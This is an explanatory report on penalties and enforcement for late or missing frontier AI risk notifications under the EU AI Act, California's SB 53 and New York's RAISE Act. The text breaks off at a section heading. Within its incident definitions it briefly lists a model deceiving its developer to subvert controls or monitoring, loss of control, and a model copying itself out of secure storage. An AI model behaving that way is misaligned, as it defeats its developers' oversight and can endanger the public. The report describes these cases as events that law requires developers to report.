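# Penalties and enforcement for late or missing frontier AI risk notifications

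## What must be reported, to whom and by when

Frontier AI risk notifications are reports that developers of the most capable AI models must by law send to a public authority. Some report that a model has passed a legal threshold. Others describe an accident or attack involving a model, or summarise how dangerous the developer thinks its own models are. The European Union's AI Act requires such notifications, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that fails to report risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the EU, up to $1 million per violation in California, and a penalty in New York rising to as much as $3 million for repeat violations.

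These laws apply to few companies. The EU duties apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A "provider" is the company that places the model on the EU market under its own name. The two states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and call a company that trains such a model a "frontier developer". A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer".

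A late notification leaves the authority less time to act. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that timely reporting is "essential" because it lets the government monitor, assess and respond to risks that are still unfolding. The New York bill, as published by the New York State Senate, contains a similar finding. If thieves copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, a warning two days later could let an authority alert likely targets, while one two months later may only help to explain the damage.

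Delay can also destroy evidence. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, the European Commission reasons that the traces leading up to an incident are scattered and short-lived, and that many have vanished by the time the provider notices a problem.

### Notice that a model has crossed a threshold

Only the EU requires a company to announce that a model has met a threshold. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", which normally happens earlier.

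The duty to notify can arise before a model is trained. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) reasons that developers allocate computing power before training, so they can estimate the total in advance. They should make that estimate before the main training run begins and notify within two weeks if it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. If the estimate is below that threshold, they should monitor the computation actually used and notify once they see that the model will exceed it. The notification must give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider may argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but doing so does not suspend its other duties. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according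 to its *General FAQ*.

In California and New York, the 10^26 threshold determines which companies the law covers, but crossing it does not trigger a notice of this kind. The closest equivalent is New York's disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must file with the Department of Financial Services (DFS) before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company's owners and contacts but does not cover the model's capabilities.

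### Reports of incidents

All three laws require incident reports, but they count different events. The EU term is "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
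- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents for comment in September 2025, according to a law firm's alert, DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft is of limited help to model providers because it covers a separate duty on companies that sell high-risk AI systems and leaves out the duty on makers of the underlying models (European Commission, 2025).

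That second duty stands in *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. Providers must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act gives no number of days. The numbers come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), a voluntary rulebook that providers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise a first report within:

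- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out of its secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The deadline for reporting a death is therefore longer than for a break-in, presumably because a break-in can keep spreading. Each period runs from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The Code allows for "exceptional circumstances". The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

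The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) of the Act does not list them separately. A signatory that concealed a theft of model weights would break its commitment under the Code, but it is much less clear whether it would also breach Article 55 if the theft had led to none of the four listed outcomes. For a provider that never signed the Code, the only deadline is "without undue delay", and the provider has to satisfy the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

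California and New York use the term "critical safety incident" and define it in the same way. It covers four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about, where catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight;
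- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow. A theft of weights that injures nobody falls outside the first event, though it would trigger the Code's five-day deadline in Europe. The California bill's whistleblower chapter uses a wider version of this event that also counts thefts that damage property. Only the deception clause requires no actual harm. Under that clause, the developer has to judge whether the behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and two careful companies could disagree about this after looking at the same logs.

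In California, a frontier developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the March 2026 amendments, the 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has.

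### Periodic and published risk documents

The remaining duties fall due on a schedule or when a developer releases a model. Every three months, large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the use of their models inside the company. They can submit these summaries through the same portal as incident reports, which is linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing. In New York, DFS has to agree to the change. Both states also require large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments. The public can check whether a company has published these documents, but can't tell when an internal-use summary is missing because those summaries are confidential.

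The European equivalent is the Model Report, in which signatories of the Code explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The AI Office must receive it by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Signatories must generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

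These documents are also where a dangerous capability is most likely to be disclosed. None of the three laws sets a short, fixed deadline for telling an authority that a model has, for example, become able to help build a weapon. A Code signatory that discovers such a capability should update its Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days to submit the update after it is "confirmed", which the Code defines as having received the company's internal approvals. In the two states, the finding may go unreported until the next periodic summary or model release, unless it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

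| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Who faces the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: threshold notice (Article 52) | European Commission | Without delay; at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will | The provider |
| EU: serious incident (Article 55) | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness under the Code | The provider |
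| EU: Model Report (Code) | AI Office | By market release; updates within five business days of internal approval | The provider, if it also breaches the Act |
| California: critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery | Large frontier developers |
| California: imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours from discovery | Large frontier developers |
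| California: internal-use risk summary | Cal OES | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers |
| New York, from 2027: critical safety incident | DFS | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Large frontier developers |
| New York, from 2027: imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours from discovery | Large frontier developers |
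| New York, from 2027: internal-use risk summary | DFS | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Large frontier developers |

In both states, a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents like any other, but the civil penalties do not apply to it. A recent revision of the AI Act did not affect the EU rows. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made substantial changes for high-risk systems but did not change the definition of a serious incident or the duties in Articles 52 and 55.

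### Fines and civil penalties

The European Commission imposes the EU penalty, an administrative fine, by its own decision. Under *Article 101*, in the Commission's consolidated text, it must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It sends the provider its preliminary findings, hears the reply and then sets the amount. The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

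A European fine stands if nobody goes to court, but an American civil penalty requires a government lawyer to sue. The company then pays only if it settles or a court orders it to. In California, only the state Attorney General can sue. Cal OES receives the incident reports but cannot impose the penalty itself. New York's Attorney General likewise enforces the RAISE Act's reporting duties, and the insurance publisher IRMI notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

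### Proving that a report was late

To prove that a report was late, whoever brings the case must show when the reporting period began and when the report arrived. The authority has the arrival date in its own records. The period usually begins with an event inside the company, such as an engineer making an estimate or a security team realizing what it had found.

Suppose a provider calculates on 1 March that a planned training run will use 2.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU notification threshold of 10^25. Training begins in April and passes the threshold on 20 May, and the Commission receives a notification on 30 May. If the two-week deadline runs from the crossing, the provider met it with a notice sent within ten days. On the Commission's reading, the two weeks ran from the 1 March calculation, so the notice was due on 15 March and arrived 76 days late. The only evidence for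 the earlier date is a planning document on the provider's servers.

For incidents, the event that starts the deadline is open to argument. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, which the statute does not define. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm on 1 June, an internal review concludes on 10 June that the event meets the legal definition, and the company reports on 20 June. The report is five days early if discovery means the review's conclusion, but four days late if it means the alarm. New York's wording leaves less room for this argument because the deadline can run from when the company learned the relevant facts, even if nobody had yet concluded that an incident had occurred. Someone must still show which facts the company knew and when.

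Neither the state laws nor the Code of Practice requires an incident report to include the date on which the developer found out about the incident. California's statute lists four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's list is the same. The Code has nine items, including the start and end dates of the incident. The authorities could ask for the discovery date on their own forms, since the state lists are minimums, but they would still be relying on the developer's word. Signatories of the Code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, so in Europe a record of the discovery date should often exist, though it would be held by the company with the most to lose from it.

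## The European Union: fines of up to 3 percent of turnover

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that sends it a threshold notice or an incident report late or not at all. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December 2026, four months after its fining power began, the Commission had not fined anyone, though it had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents earlier in the year.

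### Grounds for a fine

Under Article 101, in the text that the European Commission publishes, the Commission may fine a provider that has "intentionally or negligently" done any of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the AI Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied information that was incorrect, incomplete or misleading;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested, such as withdrawing a model from the market;
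- failed to give the Commission access to a model that it wanted to evaluate.

A late threshold notice or incident report infringes the Act's provisions. Article 101 does not list which provisions are "relevant", but a provider would struggle to argue that the reporting duties are not among them. The European Commission's published answer on its new powers, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, gives the duty to notify the Commission of a new model as its first example of an existing obligation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise advises providers to review how they track and report serious incidents before the AI Office starts scrutinizing them.

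The Commission must show intent or negligence whichever ground it uses for a fine. The Act does not define negligence. It looks easy to show for threshold notices, because the Commission expects providers to estimate the computation in advance. A provider that missed the deadline because it never made the estimate would have a weak excuse. Negligence is harder to show for incidents, because staff may honestly conclude that an event did not meet the definition of a serious incident. A note written at the time, giving the reasons for that conclusion, is probably the provider's best defence. A provider that failed to notice the incident is in a worse position, since it also has a duty to keep track of incidents.

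The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring its questions, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even without proving that a report was late. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, makes this point in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The penalty for giving the Commission false information matters for late reports because the date of discovery is hard to prove. Suppose a company discovers a serious incident on 1 June, reports it on 20 June, and tells the Commission, when asked, that it found out on 18 June. Lawyers could argue for months about whether 19 days was "undue delay", but the false answer would be much harder to dispute if an internal message showed that the company knew earlier. Carelessness is enough here too, so a company could also be fined for giving the wrong date because nobody checked the logs.

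The maximum fine for a misleading answer is the same as for a late report. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

It is less clear whether the Commission could use this ground against a false date in the original notification, which it never requested. The wording would allow it, since the clause on misleading information is not expressly limited to answers to requests. But the Commission's summary of the Article, which has no legal force, mentions only requested information.

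### The cap

The cap is the larger of two sums. For a provider with a worldwide annual turnover of T euros:

cap = max(0.03 × T, €15,000,000)

The fixed sum of €15 million applies until turnover reaches €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03), where the two sums are equal. Above that, the percentage applies.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Cap | Cap as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
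| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30 percent |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 percent |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3 percent |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3 percent |

The smallest providers therefore face the highest cap relative to their size. California and New York, by contrast, exempt smaller developers from civil penalties. The EU cap would allow a fine of 30 percent of a small European developer's turnover for a late notification, but the Commission's duty to keep fines proportionate should prevent this in practice.

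Christoph calculates that the cap for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. He also points out that the 3 percent cap is lower than those under two other EU laws, the Digital Services Act for online platforms (6 percent) and the General Data Protection Regulation (4 percent). Whether a cap of this size deters delay depends on the chance of being caught.

Article 101 leaves several details of the calculation open. It uses turnover in "the preceding financial year" without specifying what the year must precede. In EU competition law, similar wording refers to the year before the Commission's decision. If the same holds here, a large developer whose turnover doubles during an investigation will face twice the cap. The Article also does not mention affiliates, whose revenue both state laws expressly count. Christoph's figure assumes that the whole Alphabet group's turnover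 counts, whichever of its companies is legally the provider. It is also unclear whether a provider that misses a deadline and then misleads the Commission about it faces one cap or two.

### How the Commission sets the amount

The Commission has wide discretion below the cap. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, take account of proportionality and appropriateness, and set a fine that is "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 101 sets no minimum fine and no daily rate for delay, and there are no decisions to draw on, so any estimate of a typical fine would be guesswork. A company that sends a threshold notice a month late, for a model that has harmed nobody, would presumably face a small fine or none. A company that holds back an incident report for a week while other companies remain exposed to the same attack could reasonably face a much larger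 one.

There is no daily penalty for a report that is still missing. Article 101 refers to fixing the amount of "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and a periodic penalty payment is a sum that grows, usually by the day, until a company complies. But the Article empowers the Commission only to impose fines, and it gives no rate or ceiling for anything else. The phrase may have been carried over from another law. If a provider is already late, further delay increases the fine only through the "duration" factor, and only up to the cap.

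Signing the Code of Practice can also affect the size of the fine. The Commission must take into account any relevant commitments a provider has made under a code, but Article 101 does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A signatory that has kept its commitments has an obvious argument for leniency. A signatory that promised to report a death within ten days and took forty would find the delay harder to defend because it had agreed to a specific deadline, whereas a company that never signed can still argue about what "undue delay" means.

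Signing the Code has a clearer effect on how closely the AI Office watches a company. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories increased trust, as Christoph explains, while other providers can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed when Christoph wrote in May 2026. Signing probably makes an investigation less likely but a missed deadline easier to prove.

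### The route to a fine

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. It describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a provider's risk assessments with the provider, as a first tool of choice, according to the European Commission. It may turn to its formal powers where those talks are not sufficient. A case that ends in a fine would then normally go through these steps:

1. The Commission sends the provider a request for information.
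2. It opens proceedings with a view to a fine.
3. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
4. The provider replies in writing.
5. The Commission either fines the provider or closes the case by a formal decision.
6. The provider may challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, at the risk that the judges raise it.

The request for information is the most important step in proving lateness. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission can demand the documentation the Act requires providers to draw up and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That should cover the planning documents and incident logs that show when a deadline began to run. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a time limit for the answer and warn of the fines for misleading replies. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains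 fully responsible for what they send.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for the later steps. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so it may be investigating even when no formal case is open.

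Once the preliminary findings arrive, the provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It cannot ask to see the Commission's file before then. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets redacted. A limited number of its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but neither they nor the provider can see the Commission's internal papers.

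The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, it based the decision to close on incomplete or misleading information. A provider that used a false timeline to get a late-reporting case closed could therefore face the case again.

The procedural rules also set how deadlines are counted, which could decide a close case. Periods under the AI Act start on the working day after the event that triggers them. If a provider makes its estimate on a Friday, the two weeks for a threshold notice begin on the following Monday, unless that is a holiday. A document that a provider sends digitally counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, and a file that will not open does not count. The acknowledgement rule clearly covers documents in an investigation. Whether it also covers threshold notices is less clear, but a cautious provider would file early enough for the Commission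 to acknowledge the notice before the deadline.

### Limitation periods

The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years begin on the day it stops. The Commission's rules do not state whether a missed deadline counts as continuing, though that seems the natural reading, because the duty to notify does not end when the deadline passes.

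Whether a missed notification counts as a continuing infringement makes little difference to a provider that is a few weeks late. If a notice was due on 15 March 2027 and arrived on 30 May 2027, the Commission's five-year limitation period would end in either March or May 2032. The question matters a lot if the notice never arrives, because on the continuing reading the five years do not start while the provider stays silent. A company that discovers an old lapse therefore has a reason to report it late rather than never.

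Investigative steps restart the five-year period for imposing a fine. These steps include a request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. Even with restarts, the period ends after ten years, extended by any time the Commission's decision is before the Court. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it, and this period can also restart or pause.

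### Powers besides fines

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, allows this if a request for information has not produced enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it checks whether they have had business ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

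Under the procedural rules, when the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Evaluators may find a dangerous capability that the provider never disclosed, but testing the model will seldom show when the provider learned of it, so an evaluation has limited use in cases of late reporting.

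The Commission can also order changes. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, it may request a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

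"Request" is a mild word for this power, since ignoring a request is a ground for a fine.

The Commission's compliance power does not cover Articles 52 and 55, which contain the reporting duties, so the Commission has no express power to order a provider to file an overdue report. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, suggests a broader intention. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's annotated copy of the Act, the recital calls for compliance with "the obligations" to be enforceable through requests for measures, without limiting this to particular articles.

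The gap probably matters little in practice. The Commission can use a request for information to demand what a missing report should have contained. If it learns of a model that nobody notified, it can designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative under Article 52, so a provider can't reliably avoid the rules by failing to notify.

Withdrawing a model from the market could cost a large developer more than a fine, but the Commission may request it only where "necessary and appropriate". A late report alone seems unlikely to meet that test, but a late report about a danger that is still present more plausibly could.

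A case about a systemic risk can also end in a settlement. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. The mechanism is poorly suited to late notifications, because it covers commitments to reduce a risk, and a company cannot undo a missed deadline.

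The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must have preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent reason to act, such as a risk of serious damage to health. This power has a weaker legal basis than the others because it does not appear in Article 93, so a provider might argue that the Commission could not create it through procedural rules. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for disobeying an interim order, because Article 101 mentions only measures under Article 93.

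### Lapses before August 2026

In the year before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office received information from companies and held technical dialogues with them, but it could not compel answers or impose fines. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began on 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. A missing notice for one of those models is therefore not yet a lapse.

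For newer models, a provider's exposure to fines depends largely on whether the lapse had ended by 2 August 2026. If a threshold notice was due in January 2026 and was still missing in August, the Commission could fine the provider for its failure to notify after 2 August without relying on its earlier conduct.

If the same notice arrived in March 2026, the case would be much more doubtful. The procedural rules give the Commission five years from the conduct and make no exception for conduct before August 2026, so on their wording alone a fine would be possible until 2031. The provider would argue that the fining power did not yet apply in March and that EU law does not allow retroactive penalties. The Commission could answer that the duty was already binding and the Act postponed only its enforcement. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Commission has an obvious incentive to choose a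 first case that does not raise them.

A misleading answer to the Commission given after 2 August 2026 is a new infringement, even if the question concerns an earlier event. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission asked both companies in October 2026 for details of security breaches by their AI agents. OpenAI had disclosed its breach in July. The Commission can fine either company for a false reply, whether or not it can act on the timing of any report.

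### Enforcement so far

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had taken no action beyond those requests. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, did not weaken the fines or the AI Office's investigative powers. The consolidated text marks no changes to Article 101 or Articles 91 to 93, and Wilson Sonsini confirms that the delay for high-risk systems does not affect the Office's new powers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment expands the Office's enforcement role. Under the proposal that Christoph described in May, the Office would also supervise AI systems whose developer built the underlying model, along with AI in very large online platforms.

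Christoph doubts that the Office has enough staff for this. The unit that oversees the most capable models is small, and he cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A short-staffed office is likely to concentrate on serious incidents that are already public rather than enforce routine deadlines.

The Commission also faces political pressure over fines. After it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies, US President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Most of the developers that the AI Act's reporting duties cover are American, so a large fine for a late report could bring a similar response.

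The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest companies. Its main duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph recounts that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office opens its first proceedings this winter and moves at the same pace, a fine before 2028 would be fairly quick.

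## California: civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation

In California, a large frontier developer that reports a critical safety incident late or not at all can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law does not explain how to count violations. If a company reports ten incidents 30 days late, the maximum could be $10 million if each incident is a violation, or $300 million if each day of delay is. As of 7 December 2026, the Attorney General did not appear to have sought a penalty under the law.

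### What the law penalises

The penalty provision is only two sentences long. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can face a penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a compliant version of a document that the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its own safety framework;
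- fails to report an incident "as required" by the law's reporting section;
- fails to comply with its own safety framework.

An incident report sent after the 15-day deadline breaks the duty to report "as required", even if it is complete, because the deadline is part of the reporting section. The law is a little less clear about late summaries of risk from internal use, which are due every three months. It penalises a failure to "transmit" them, so a developer that sent one two months late could argue that it did transmit it. A court would probably reject that argument because it would let companies ignore the schedule.

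The section does not mention intent or negligence, whereas the European Commission has to prove one or the other. A California company that reports late because it miscounted the days has still broken the law. Good faith is a defence only to a charge of making a false statement, and only if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

The penalty must depend on "the severity of the violation", so the company's state of mind could still affect the amount. The section does not define severity, list any factors or set a minimum. A court would presumably consider how long the delay lasted, whether it harmed anyone and whether the company was hiding something. Until a court decides a case, nobody can estimate the typical penalty for a late report.

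One late report might break two of these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to satisfy the California law, commits the company to giving authorities information about reportable incidents "within the required deadlines". If OpenAI reported an incident late, the Attorney General could allege both a failure to report and a failure to follow the framework, and ask for up to $2 million. OpenAI would reply that the state can't penalise the same delay twice, and the law's penalty section does not settle whether it can.

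The section provides only for monetary penalties, so the Attorney General would need another law to get a court to order a company to file an overdue report. The section also sets no time limit for suing. California's Code of Civil Procedure generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, compared with the five years the European Commission has to impose a fine. Depending on when that year begins, a company that hid an incident for long enough might escape the penalty.

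### Smaller developers

The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that concealed a fatal loss of control would break the law but face no penalty under section 22757.15.

Two analyses by legislative staff, written while the bill was in the Assembly, show how this mismatch arose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), from July, describes a bill in which the reporting duty and the penalties both applied to "large developers", which the committee's amendments defined as having revenue above $100 million. By the committee's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025), in September, the bill required all frontier developers to report incidents, but the penalties applied only to those above a revenue threshold that had risen to $500 million.

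The companies in this gap are unlikely to be tiny, since a finding in the July draft put the cost of developing models above 10^26 operations at hundreds of millions of dollars. The typical case would be a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sells little. Such a company could grow quickly, for example from $300 million in revenue in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027. Because the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, the company would not become a large frontier developer until 2028. On the natural reading, it would therefore face no penalty for an incident that it should have reported in 2027.

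Business groups also disliked the revenue threshold. In a joint letter reproduced in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. Only the Legislature can change the threshold, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer.

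### Counting violations

The $1 million cap applies "per violation", but the section does not define a violation. If a developer discovers ten separate critical safety incidents and reports each one 45 days later, 30 days after the deadline, it is therefore unclear how many violations the developer has committed.

| Way of counting | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident is one violation | 10 | $10 million |
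| Each day of delay for each incident is one violation | 10 × 30 = 300 | $300 million |

The wording favours counting violations by incident rather than by day. The section penalises a developer that "fails to report an incident", so each unreported incident looks like one violation. The July draft supports this reading because it treated the late submission of a document as a single violation, which the developer could correct by submitting the document. Legislators also usually write it into the statute when they want a penalty to grow by the day.

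Counting each day of delay as a separate violation would also produce penalties that are hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. A single report filed a year late would carry a maximum penalty of $365 million, yet the committee's staff described the bill in September as taking a "very light-touch approach".

There is a reasonable argument for counting each day of delay as a separate violation. If each incident counts once, the cap is the same for a report that is one day late as for one that is a year late, so a developer that has already missed the deadline has less reason to hurry. The Attorney General could partly address this by arguing that a longer delay is a more severe violation, but only up to $1 million. A court would probably still count by incident. The Attorney General might plead the daily count anyway, because even a small chance of a $300 million penalty would pressure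 a company to settle.

The number of incidents can also be uncertain, because the law has no rule for separating one incident from another. If a developer loses control of a model and the model injures people in three cities over a week, the company could count one incident and the state could count three.

### How the penalty shrank

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, carried much larger penalties. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and SB 53. According to the committee's September analysis, a developer whose model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for repeat offences. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for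 a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, although he wrote in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Its penalties are only roughly comparable to those in SB 53, because the large ones would have punished harm or imminent danger, whereas SB 53 punishes failures to disclose and broken promises.

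SB 53 originally left the penalty unspecified. In July 2025 Wiener agreed to a scale of penalties based on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. By September a single cap had replaced the scale.

| Violation | Maximum in July 2025 draft | Maximum in final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without a material risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
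| Knowing without a material risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, repeat | $10 million | $1 million |

The September analysis correctly states that this change reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. For an ordinary late filing, the cap rose a hundredfold. The July draft would also have given a developer 30 days to correct a first minor violation after the Attorney General notified it, so a company that forgot to file a summary could have filed it then and paid nothing. The final law has no such grace period, though a court applying the severity test would probably impose far less than $1 million for a harmless oversight.

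The trade associations objected to the final version for this reason, complaining that it allowed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. This argument is weaker, because the law lets a developer file a short first report and amend it as it learns more.

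Other changes made a penalty less likely without changing its amount. The Legislature dropped a requirement in the July version that large developers hire independent auditors every year from 2030. The auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its own safety policy, which had to cover how it monitored and responded to incidents, and sent the Attorney General a summary. An auditor with access to internal records might well have found an unreported incident.

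It also shortened the list of events that a company must report. In the July version, critical safety incidents included any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in its developer's safety policy. The second event would have given California its own threshold notice, based on a model's capabilities rather than computing power. Under the final law, neither event is reportable by itself.

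The September analysis attributes the narrowing of the bill to "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

### Cal OES and the Attorney General

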